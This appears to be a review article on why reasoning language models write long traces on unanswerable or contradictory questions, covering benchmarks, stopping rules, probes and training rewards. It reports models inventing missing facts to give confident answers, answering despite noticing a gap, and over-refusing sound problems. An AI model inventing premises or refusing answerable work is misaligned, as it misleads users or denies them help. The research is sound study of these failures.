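# Overthinking in large language models on ambiguous and ill-posed questions: causes, statistical detection and trade-offs

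## What is overthinking, and what makes a question ill-posed?

In research on large language models, overthinking means writing reasoning that does not improve the final reply. Researchers first described it on easy questions that needed almost no reasoning. A different form appears on questions that reasoning cannot settle, because a fact is missing, two stated facts conflict or the wording has more than one meaning.

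A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of one. A longer output takes longer to arrive and costs more, because providers bill by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called a trace, before its final answer. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) warns against taking the term "reasoning" literally, since the trace works through a task step by step but need not resemble human reasoning.

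Reasoning models became popular after September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computing power used to train it, and also with the computing power it used while answering. Researchers call the second effect test-time scaling. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. Longer reasoning traces do not account for all of that gap, since o1 was also trained in a new way.

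*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes a prevailing expectation that more thinking leads to better answers. Developers now offer settings for how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, according to Raschka. The expectation holds up fairly well on average. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning traces often raise accuracy, and examines the cases where they add nothing or turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy usually follows an inverted U, rising and then falling as traces grow.

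### Overthinking on easy questions

The term "overthinking" dates from December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models to add 2 and 3. The o1-style models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One response, from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, contained 13 solutions. The first reached 5 within 39 tokens, but the response continued to 901 tokens as the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals.

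Chen and colleagues looked at three sets of mathematics problems, ranging from elementary school to high-school competition level. When a response contained a correct answer, its first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases. Both models they tested wrote more rounds of solutions for the easier competition problems than for the harder ones, but the total number of tokens rose with difficulty. A long trace therefore doesn't prove overthinking, since a hard problem may require that length.

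Later papers define overthinking slightly differently. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) starts from output length, while the survey also counts the loss of accuracy that can come with excessive length. The definition "reasoning that does not improve the final reply" covers both the waste and the harm, but it gives no way to decide whether a particular step was unnecessary.

### Questions with a missing premise

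In all of these cases the question has an answer. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats overthinking on questions without an answer as a separate kind. It identifies ordinary overthinking by comparing different models on the same well-posed question, and the new kind by comparing a model's responses to well-posed questions with its responses to questions that lack a needed fact. The reasoning models in the study typically wrote two to four times as much when a needed fact was missing.

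The remedy differs too. In the trace about 2 plus 3, everything after the point where the answer first appears could be deleted without changing the reply, but a trace about a question with a missing fact has no such point. Cutting that trace short saves tokens, but a good outcome also requires a different reply that identifies the missing fact.

Fan and colleagues define such questions formally. Let P be a set of premises and Q a question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers that follow logically from P and resolve Q. Remove one premise and call the remaining set P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

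|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars stand for the number of members in a set. In words, the full question has exactly one valid answer, and the question without the premise has some other number of them.

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, which was 25% off the original price, and the task is to find the original price, p. Since 0.75 × p = 19.50, p = 26 and F(P, Q) contains the single answer $26. If the size of the discount is removed, then p = 19.50 / (1 − d), with d unknown. A discount of 10% gives $21.67, one of 25% gives $26 and one of 50% gives $39. No particular price follows from the remaining premises, so F(P′, Q) is empty. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) allows for either no values or several when a premise is missing. There are many values if we count the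 prices that remain possible instead of those that follow from the premises, but the question is ill-posed under either count because neither gives exactly one answer.

The requirement on the full question excludes questions that never had a single answer. The requirement on the reduced question excludes deletions that make no difference, such as removing the detail that Kyle's book was last year's best-seller. Fan and colleagues deleted one number from each of their GSM8K problems, then checked the results by hand and discarded those that a reader could still solve, which left 582 problems.

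GPT-4o, which does not write long traces, replied to the reduced question with the general formula and a request for the discount. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote early in its trace that the question gave no discount. It then continued for more than thirty paragraphs, assumed a discount of 25%, which was the deleted figure, and answered $26. The original problem may have been in the model's training data, or it may have chosen 25% because it is a common discount. Either way, a grader using the original answer key would mark $26 correct, although nothing in the reduced question supports it.

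*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) describes this defect as a set of equations with too few known values. An example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" If x₀ is the number of eggs at the start, x₁ the number eaten and y the number left, then y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1, which is not enough to determine y. This formulation is useful because it also identifies the missing information, which is the smallest set of unknowns whose values would determine y. Here that set contains only x₀, since x₁ is already given.

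### Contradictory, ambiguous and merely hard questions

Missing premises also occur outside arithmetic. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The answer depends on the dog's weight, which the owner doesn't state.

A question can also state too much. Suppose Kyle's book originally cost $30, the discount was 25% and Kyle paid $19.50. How much did Kyle save? A quarter off $30 leaves $22.50, so the three statements cannot all be true. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEdit*, define this type of question as one where no assignment of values satisfies every condition, although smaller groups of conditions are consistent. Any two of the statements about the book fit together, and each pair gives its own answer:

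- The $30 price and the 25% discount give a saving of $7.50.
- The $30 price and the $19.50 payment give $10.50.
- The discount and the payment give $6.50.

Tang and colleagues want a model to give all such answers and state the assumption behind each. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, instead train models to label contradictory problems unsolvable. Under either approach, giving a single confident figure is a mistake.

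Ambiguous wording causes trouble before any solving begins. Li and colleagues describe two stages, in which a reader first turns the words into a problem and then solves it. An ambiguous question yields several problems at the first stage, each of which may be solvable. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) gives the example "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", where the date depends on the country. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) warns that a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens working on the wrong reading. How ambiguous a question is in practice also depends on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes a question that fits two films, where one model has the facts about both and another about only one. The second model may well write a trace without any sign of doubt, so a detector would have little to detect.

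A hard but well-posed question has exactly one answer, though finding it takes work. Fan and colleagues use a competition problem about a school of 360 students. Of these, 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry, and another 15 take none of them. Calculus has 180 students, and chemistry has twice as many as physics. 75 students take both calculus and chemistry, 75 take both physics and chemistry, and 30 take both physics and calculus. The task is to find how many take physics. The 345 students who take at least one subject must equal the sum of the three enrolments, minus the three overlaps, plus the 15 students who take all three, since they have been added three times and subtracted three times. With n students in physics, 345 = (180 + n + 2n) − 180 + 15, so n = 110. If the problem doesn't say that chemistry has twice as many students as physics, the same calculation gives only the combined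 enrolment in physics and chemistry, which is 330. The two versions look similar, and a solver has to do most of the algebra before seeing that information is missing.

Reasoning traces on hard and flawed questions can also look alike. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 switch between lines of thought more often on harder problems, using words such as "alternatively". Fan and colleagues found that the same word also appeared more often when they removed a premise. Since token counts also rise with difficulty, neither length nor hesitation by itself separates a flawed question from a hard one. Stopping the trace early on the reduced school problem loses only a guess, but doing so on the complete version discards an answer the model might have been a few lines from reaching. Hard questions are also the ones where long reasoning is worthwhile.

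Peng and colleagues treat difficulty and unsolvability as independent properties, and report that models confuse the two. In their tests, Google's Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of sound AIME problems but flagged only 21.2% of the 47 in which they had planted a contradiction. People also write flawed questions by mistake. Those in *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, are submissions that its editors had rejected for logical gaps or missing assumptions.

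### The detection task

A model should usually abstain when a question is ill-posed. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. Fan and colleagues count only replies that identify the missing premise and then either decline to answer or ask for the premise. *Soohak* marks a refusal wrong if it does not engage with the mathematics. A bare "I don't know" would meet the first definition but fail the other two criteria, so abstention rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

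Early stopping ends a reasoning trace before the model would have ended it, and a stopping rule determines when. Stopping early does not by itself produce an abstention. Someone still has to choose what happens next, and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three options: summarise the trace to convey the uncertainty, ask the user for clarification, or decline to answer.

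Xie and colleagues also state the practical problem most clearly. Users of a reasoning model deployed for a class of tasks, such as mathematics, send it both well-posed and ill-posed questions without saying which are which. The stopping rule's false positive rate, the share of well-posed questions on which it wrongly halts the reasoning, should stay at or below a chosen limit α, such as 5%. Its power, the share of ill-posed questions on which it halts, should be as high as possible. Either measure is easy to satisfy alone, since a rule that never halts has a false positive rate of zero and one that always halts has a power of 100%.

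By this definition, stopping the reasoning trace on 2 plus 3 after its first solution would count as a false positive, although it would do no harm. The measure is suited to detecting flawed questions but is of little use for studying how to shorten the reasoning on sound ones.

The limit α must also be small, because most questions in ordinary use are presumably well-posed. Suppose 40 questions in 1,000 are ill-posed. A rule with a power of 70% halts 28 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also halts 48 of the other 960, so most of its interventions are mistakes.

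Well-posed questions are easy to collect, so a practitioner can use the model's traces on them as a calibration set, the examples used to set the rule's threshold before deployment. Ill-posed questions can't be covered in the same way, because nobody can list in advance all the ways users will leave something out. Even on well-posed questions, the rule can fail if real questions are harder than the calibration questions. Xie and colleagues tried the simplest rule, a limit on trace length set from GSM8K problems. It wrongly halted 4.50% of well-posed questions from the same source and 20.67% of those in a small set built by Fan and colleagues, where traces run longer.

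## Do models reason longer when a question cannot be answered?

In April 2025, Fan and colleagues compared how twelve models, seven of them reasoning models, responded to intact and flawed questions. They counted every token of each response, including the final reply, and used GPT-4o to judge from that reply whether the model had abstained.

They built four sets of flawed questions:

- 50 formulas that a program assembled from variables and operators, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", with no values for a and b.
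- 300 items from SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school word problems, in which they attached the question from one problem to the story from another. One item describes Paco's cookies and then asks how many pencils "she" has.
- The 582 GSM8K problems with one number deleted.
- 58 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, each with one premise deleted by hand. The school enrolment problem is one of them.

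Only the GSM8K and MATH problems have intact versions for comparison. On GSM8K, all seven reasoning models wrote more when a number was missing, while all five conventional models wrote somewhat less. These are the results for seven of the twelve:

| Model | Tokens, intact question | Tokens, number deleted | Ratio | Abstention, number deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (conventional) | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
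| Gemini 1.5 (conventional) | 156 | 103 | 0.7 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote about sixteen times as much as GPT-4o on the reduced problems and abstained about a third as often. o1 is the exception because it abstained more often than any of the conventional models, even though it more than doubled its output when a number was missing. It still used fewer tokens on these problems than DeepSeek-R1 used on intact ones. A model can therefore overthink a flawed question and still correctly abstain.

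For two other reasoning models, Fan and colleagues list identical lengths on the intact questions of both sets: 1,896 tokens for s1.1-32B and 5,037 for QwQ-32B. This looks like a copying error, so the ratios for these two models are less reliable.

Models abstained less often on the MATH problems, and DeepSeek-R1 and o1 wrote longer responses to the reduced versions than to the intact ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,268 tokens on the reduced versions against 3,200 on the intact ones, and abstained on only 3.8%, about two questions. o1 wrote 4,189 tokens against 2,502 and abstained on 30.8%. GPT-4o's length hardly changed, but it abstained on only 15.4%, so its short responses did not keep it from answering unanswerable questions when the missing information was hard to notice.

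Even when a question was obviously flawed, DeepSeek-R1 did not always abstain or keep its response short. When the question had nothing to do with the story, it abstained 84.3% of the time but used 1,996 tokens on average, compared with 122 for GPT-4o. On the formulas with undefined variables, it used 4,757 tokens and abstained 6.0% of the time, while GPT-4o abstained 70.0% of the time.

Much of the additional text seems to be repetition. Fan and colleagues split s1.1's responses into paragraphs and scored how similar the paragraphs were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.50 on flawed questions and 0.45 on intact ones. The gap is modest, but they included only responses of more than 50 paragraphs, and s1.1 averaged 29 paragraphs on intact questions. The responses they scored for intact questions were therefore unusually long and may have been repetitive too.

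### Does longer reasoning lead to more abstention?

AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept 17 and made three more by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions. Some have no known answer, some assume something false, and others depend on personal opinion, recent events or details that the user left out. A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgements matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

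To isolate the effect of training a model to reason, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with the conventional models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have abstained. They also did worse on the mathematics and science sets, the subjects in which reasoning models usually do best.

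Another experiment varied the length of reasoning directly. The researchers interrupted s1.1 after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning and made it answer. With larger budgets, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Its abstention rate stayed flat on the GSM8K variant and fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. The distilled DeepSeek model behaved the same way, while results for o1's effort setting were mixed.

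This is better evidence about the effect of length than a correlation between long traces and bad replies, because the researchers controlled the length. It doesn't cover very long traces, however. Fan and colleagues found that s1.1 averaged 5,024 tokens on GSM8K problems with a number deleted, so even the largest budget here would probably have cut many traces short.

Reasoning models behaved differently on a third benchmark. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 1,129 flawed problems, each made by editing an existing problem and paired with the original. In one original, Zaid earns $6,000, spends two thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives $700 to his daughter, which leaves $800. The flawed version changes the donation to three quarters, which leaves only $500, too little for the $700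 gift. One reasoning model responded to this version with more than 14,000 tokens of corrections and new attempts.

Ma and colleagues gave a response one point if it identified and explained the flaw and proposed a valid fix, and half a point if it did this partly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.815 and GPT-4o 0.607. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.218, while one of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0.630. But QwQ-32B-Preview, also a reasoning model, scored 0.605, about the same as GPT-4o.

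These results seem to contradict the other two studies, perhaps because the flaws differ. Only about a tenth of the problems lack a needed fact, while most contain a false assumption or contradict themselves. Working through Zaid's budget gives minus $200, which shows that something is wrong, but working through the problem about Kyle's book will never produce the missing discount. Longer reasoning may therefore help with contradictions and do little for missing facts. The scoring also differs, as it gives credit for explaining a flaw and not only for declining to answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the edits from which the researchers selected the flawed problems, which may have favoured it, although Grok-3 scored higher still, at 0.891.

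On the cost of that reasoning, the studies agree. Ma and colleagues counted phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood", and found that they became much more frequent in reasoning models' responses to flawed problems but not in those of other models. They also measured how varied the wording was. If pᵢ is the share of a response of T tokens that consists of token i, their measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, divided by log₂ T.

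It equals 1 when no token recurs and falls as a response repeats itself. For reasoning models, it was 0.1 to 0.15 lower on flawed problems. Longer texts reuse common words more, so some of this difference could come from length alone.

### Prompts designed to provoke reasoning

The longest outputs come from prompts that researchers chose to provoke them. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025), short for "Don't Reason", contains 150 prompts that people find easy. Fifty are unanswerable, and the others include references to documents that don't exist, faulty arithmetic and needlessly convoluted questions. Reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same prompts.

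That ratio compares different models on prompts that have no versions without the flaw, so it can't separate any effect of the flaw from the general wordiness of reasoning models. In an updated account, also titled *DNR Bench*, Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) explain that they tried their initial prompts on several models and looked for failures, including long outputs. The figure of 70 shows how bad the problem can get, but it is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

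One prompt describes a recipe with 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60%, and the frosting and glaze share the remaining 80 mL equally, which gives them 40 mL each, yet the frosting uses 70 mL. A distilled DeepSeek model noticed the contradiction early but still wrote more than 29,000 tokens. Another repeated the same block of text 120 times when asked the colour of stage curtains that the prompt never described. Fan and colleagues mention security research on deliberately slowing down reasoning models. Flawed prompts could likewise be used to run up a provider's costs.

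Within a limit of 1,000 tokens, GPT-4o handled 42% of the unanswerable prompts correctly, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking handled 12%, and DeepSeek-R1 handled none. A limit that low counts against any model that needs more tokens to reach the right reply. When Bamgbose and colleagues removed the limit and told the models to decline unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average across all five categories.

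The 2026 version adds models that can adjust how much they reason. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still used more than 2,000 tokens on average, about ten times as many as GPT-4o, and answered 22% of the unanswerable prompts correctly. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models used about 1,000 tokens and got between 0% and 16% right. Changing their effort setting made little difference.

### How people compare

A person might also spend longer on a question with a missing fact, perhaps by rereading it to check. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 126 people recruited online and analysed the 83 who passed the attention checks. Each participant saw examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, then worked through six more, a mix of arithmetic and common-sense questions. For each, they first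 chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or what was missing.

The researchers found no credible difference in response time between the answerable and unanswerable questions. The estimated difference on a logarithmic scale was 0.03 (95% credible interval −0.14 to 0.19), or about 3%, but the data are also compatible with a difference of 13% in one direction or 21% in the other. The study therefore makes a doubling very unlikely, though it doesn't show that the times were equal. A doubling is the smallest increase that Fan and colleagues describe as typical of reasoning models.

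Response time is only roughly comparable to trace length, and here it included typing. Participants also knew from the examples that some questions had no answer. Even so, they recognised answerable questions more reliably than unanswerable ones, so people have some of the same difficulty as models.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from QuestBench and AbstentionBench. Every model abstained less accurately than the participants. The models' reasoning traces tended to be longer on unanswerable questions, with a posterior probability of 85%, which is weaker support than the large ratios reported in 2025 might suggest. The researchers had told the models that information might be missing and to stop reasoning as soon as they noticed a gap, which may have reduced the difference. They also capped responses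 at 10,000 tokens, which would have shortened the longest traces. The conventional versions of the same models showed no credible difference in length.

### Why length is a poor sign of a flawed question

Xie and colleagues ran twelve open reasoning models on mathematics and science questions and report that some do not necessarily write longer traces when a question is ill-posed. Trace length on sound questions also varied greatly from one question set to another.

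The average length can also rise while many traces stay the same. Suppose seven traces in ten remain at 1,000 tokens when a fact is missing and the other three grow to 5,000. The average more than doubles, to 2,200, but a single trace would usually look normal. This fits the results of Xie and colleagues, who used length to detect flawed questions. In their most favourable comparison, a length limit that few traces for sound questions exceeded caught less than a third of the ill-posed questions.

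A short trace doesn't mean that a model has detected the flaw in a question, either. Without intervention, the twelve models abstained on 6.75% of ill-posed questions in the set closest to GSM8K and on about 1% in the set derived from MATH.

### Results for current models

These length figures are for models from 2024 and 2025 or fairly small open models, and none covers the strongest models of late 2026. More recent studies do measure whether such models reject flawed questions, and the best models have become much better at it.

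Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was sound and the other described something physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that a problem could be flawed. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 5 rejected 23, the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven, and Haiku 4.5, a small model, rejected two.

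These scores need to be compared with the results on the sound versions. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems but also 14 sound ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. Ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the differences between models well either. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate test problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected seven.

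Impossible mechanics problems resemble Zaid's budget more than Kyle's book, because a correct calculation exposes the conflict. Current models look less reliable on a different task. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice science questions whose correct option had been replaced with a wrong one. On average, the models' abstention rate was only 5.05 percentage points higher than on the original questions, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had rejected every impossible mechanics problem, was not one of them. Astra had already abstained on 63.0% of the original questions, so its high abstention rate came more from general caution than from detecting the missing answer.

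Evidence on whether more reasoning helps newer models is mixed. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-235B on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. Their score gives the most credit for asking about the gap, less for an answer in terms of the unknown, and the least for declining. The model scored 6.75 when it reasoned and 12.32 when it answered directly. However, 12.32 is higher than the model's score on any of the six types of flaw, so it can't be an ordinary average of those scores, and the two modes scored similarly on the individual types. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that reasoning hurt.

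In a medical test, the effect of more reasoning depended on the model. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added misleading statements to questions that did have correct answers. With more reasoning, the rate at which these statements misled the model fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.6% to 39.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite also became more accurate on the unaltered questions, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the additional reasoning was worthwhile.

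## Do models notice the flaw in the question, and why do they carry on?

When a model answers an unanswerable question, its trace may show no sign of the flaw, or the model may clearly state there that something is missing and still answer. This difference matters for any stopping rule that relies on signs of doubt.

### How often traces mention the flaw

Fan and colleagues split the responses of four reasoning models at blank lines and asked GPT-4o, one paragraph at a time, whether the paragraph expressed doubt that the question had specified everything the answer depends on. On the GSM8K problems with a number deleted, between 83.3% and 100% of responses contained a suspicious paragraph. The first such paragraph was, on average, between the second and the fourth in the response. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 54 paragraphs per response and first expressed suspicion around the second, yet it seldom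 abstained.

The suspicion rates may be too high. Fan and colleagues did not run the check on responses to intact questions, so we don't know how often GPT-4o would have flagged those too. They describe its verdicts as "not very stable" and repeated each check three times to compensate. Checking every paragraph also makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of paragraphs at random, it would flag 66% of responses with 54 paragraphs. In those responses, however, its first flag would come after the twentieth paragraph on average. Random error therefore can't explain flags that come around the second paragraph, although an opening that restates the question might sometimes have triggered a false alarm.

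Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found much lower rates. They measured detection, meaning that the response recognises that information is missing, separately from abstention in the final reply. Their judge, also a language model, read each response as a whole and agreed with human labels on detection in 96% of a sample of 300. The questions included mathematics problems with a missing premise and incomplete questions about history, science and medicine. When the researchers audited 200 abstentions, every one mentioned the gap, so their rates divide the responses into three groups:

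| Model | Gap not mentioned | Gap mentioned, question answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, after further training | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, after further training | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% |

Before the further training, most unsupported answers came from responses that never mentioned the missing information (60% for Qwen3 and 67% for the DeepSeek model). A deleted number in a grade-school problem is easier to spot than a missing symptom in a medical case. This may explain much of the difference from Fan and colleagues' results.

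The further training was reinforcement learning on missing-premise problems, with a reward for abstaining. Gu and colleagues call it "plain" because it lacks the additions they propose. They report two detection rates for Qwen3 after this training, 77.8% in their text and 69.4% in their main table, which the table above uses. Qwen3 still mentioned the missing premise and then answered on 14.2% of questions if the higher rate is right, or 5.8% if the lower one is, so it is unclear how much of the gap between detection and abstention remained.

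Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how much of a trace comes before the first mention of missing information. It was at most about a quarter, so the models wrote most of the trace after that mention, even though they had been instructed to stop there. The judge used to find these mentions classified each sentence separately, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on more than 700 sentences that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. If it wrongly flagged 13% of the sentences that don't mention missing information, it would usually make a false detection within the first eight or so. The first real mention may therefore come later than they report, at least in some traces.

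### Interrupted traces and hidden states

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on flawed competition problems. Although the prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the information was insufficient, they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems. Otherwise, they either invented the missing details and gave an answer or ran past the 10,000-token limit without reaching one.

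The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at many points and demanded an immediate answer. In more than half of the traces that had never finished, the model could give a correct "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The rate was lower for traces that had ended in an invented answer, but still substantial. This is good evidence that the models could have replied differently, though a long trace has more stopping points and so more chances to produce a correct "I don't know". When the researchers asked the models to explain why the question was unanswerable, a high proportion of the explanations were correct. This is weaker evidence, because the request reveals that the question has a flaw.

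Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model computes each token through successive layers of numbers, known as hidden states. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a list of these numbers, x, and computes

p = σ(θ · x),

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For a new trace, they averaged p over the tokens written so far and classified the question as unanswerable if the average exceeded 0.5. The probe's accuracy rose as the trace progressed, and for most models it exceeded 0.8 by the end.

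Some of the labels were probably wrong. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built the problem collection by having OpenAI's o3-mini edit sound problems, and only 87% of the edits they checked by hand had the intended effect. Wrong labels would normally lower a probe's measured accuracy, so the signal may be somewhat stronger than the measured 0.8.

The probe is harder to interpret because hidden states reflect the text a model has already written, and by the end of a trace that text often mentions missing information. The probe may be detecting those sentences rather than a separate internal judgement. A probe can also detect information the model doesn't use to produce its reply. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a similar probe to stop the traces of a small Qwen3 model. The model's abstention accuracy hardly changed, at 79%, and it wrongly declined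 a third of the answerable questions.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models recognise the flaw but lack the confidence to act on it. They measured confidence in each forced "I don't know" as the geometric mean of the most likely token's probability at each step. It was lower in traces that ended in failure than in those that ended in abstention. But a simpler reading is that the failed traces contained weaker evidence of the flaw, so "err knowingly" in the paper's title is stronger than the results support.

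### Rewards and training questions

"Carrying on" covers both writing a long trace and then answering instead of abstaining. Most of the proposed causes explain one behaviour better than the other.

The best-tested explanation for why models answer flawed questions is the reward used in training. Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model makes many attempts at each question, a program compares the final answers with an answer key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours the guess.

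Shi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all answerable, and measured how often each model refused unanswerable questions before and after. The refusal rate fell for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP, the set of unanswerable word problems. That model already answered most of those questions before the training, so the training worsened an existing tendency.

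In one of their examples, someone erases one number from a set of consecutive positive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. If the set starts at 1, the erased number must be 7. When the researchers deleted the starting point, the model trained only on answerable problems assumed that the set had 18 numbers and answered 37. It did not mention any missing information in the printed trace.

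They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the UMWP questions. The reward rule shows why the mixture matters. Let q be the probability that a question is unanswerable, judging from its wording, and p the chance that the model answers it correctly if it is sound. Refusing earns q points on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so refusing pays only when

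q > (1 − q)p.

If every training question has an answer, q is zero and refusing never has the higher expected reward. In a mixed set, the threshold depends on difficulty. If the model solves a type of problem 90% of the time, refusing has the higher expected reward once q exceeds 0.47. If it solves only 10%, the threshold is 0.09, so the reward can favour refusing a hard but sound question. This may help explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of 2023 competition problems was 50% with the mixed training and 57% without it. Its accuracy also fell by five points on the much easier GSM8K, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

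The experiment shows that this kind of training reduces refusals, but not whether the reward or the choice of questions is responsible, because a reward for refusing only takes effect when some questions should be refused. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed with the 10% mixture and needed about 30%.

Shi and colleagues did not report trace lengths, so their results do little to explain why models write so much before answering. Fan and colleagues suspect that developers place too few limits on length during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's training divides the reward for a response equally among its tokens, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* encourages longer traces. If a wrong answer scores −1, each token's share is −0.002 in a 500-token response but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one, so training discourages each token of a long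 wrong response less than each token of a short one. Neither group tested its explanation on flawed questions.

Later training experiments suggest that rewarding abstention corrects some replies but doesn't reliably shorten the reasoning traces. When Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded correct abstentions as well as correct answers, with no penalty for length, their models abstained more often, but the average trace on unanswerable questions only shrank from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. When Gu and colleagues used a similar reward, Qwen3's responses fell from 2,839 tokens to 1,200, although that reward included a small length-based term, according to their appendix.

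### Imitation and reasoning training

Many reasoning models learn from the outputs of another reasoning model, a process called distillation. Fan and colleagues tested whether this can pass on overthinking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a conventional model, on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. On GSM8K problems, it then wrote longer responses to both intact and flawed questions, and a difference in length appeared between the two. It also abstained less often.

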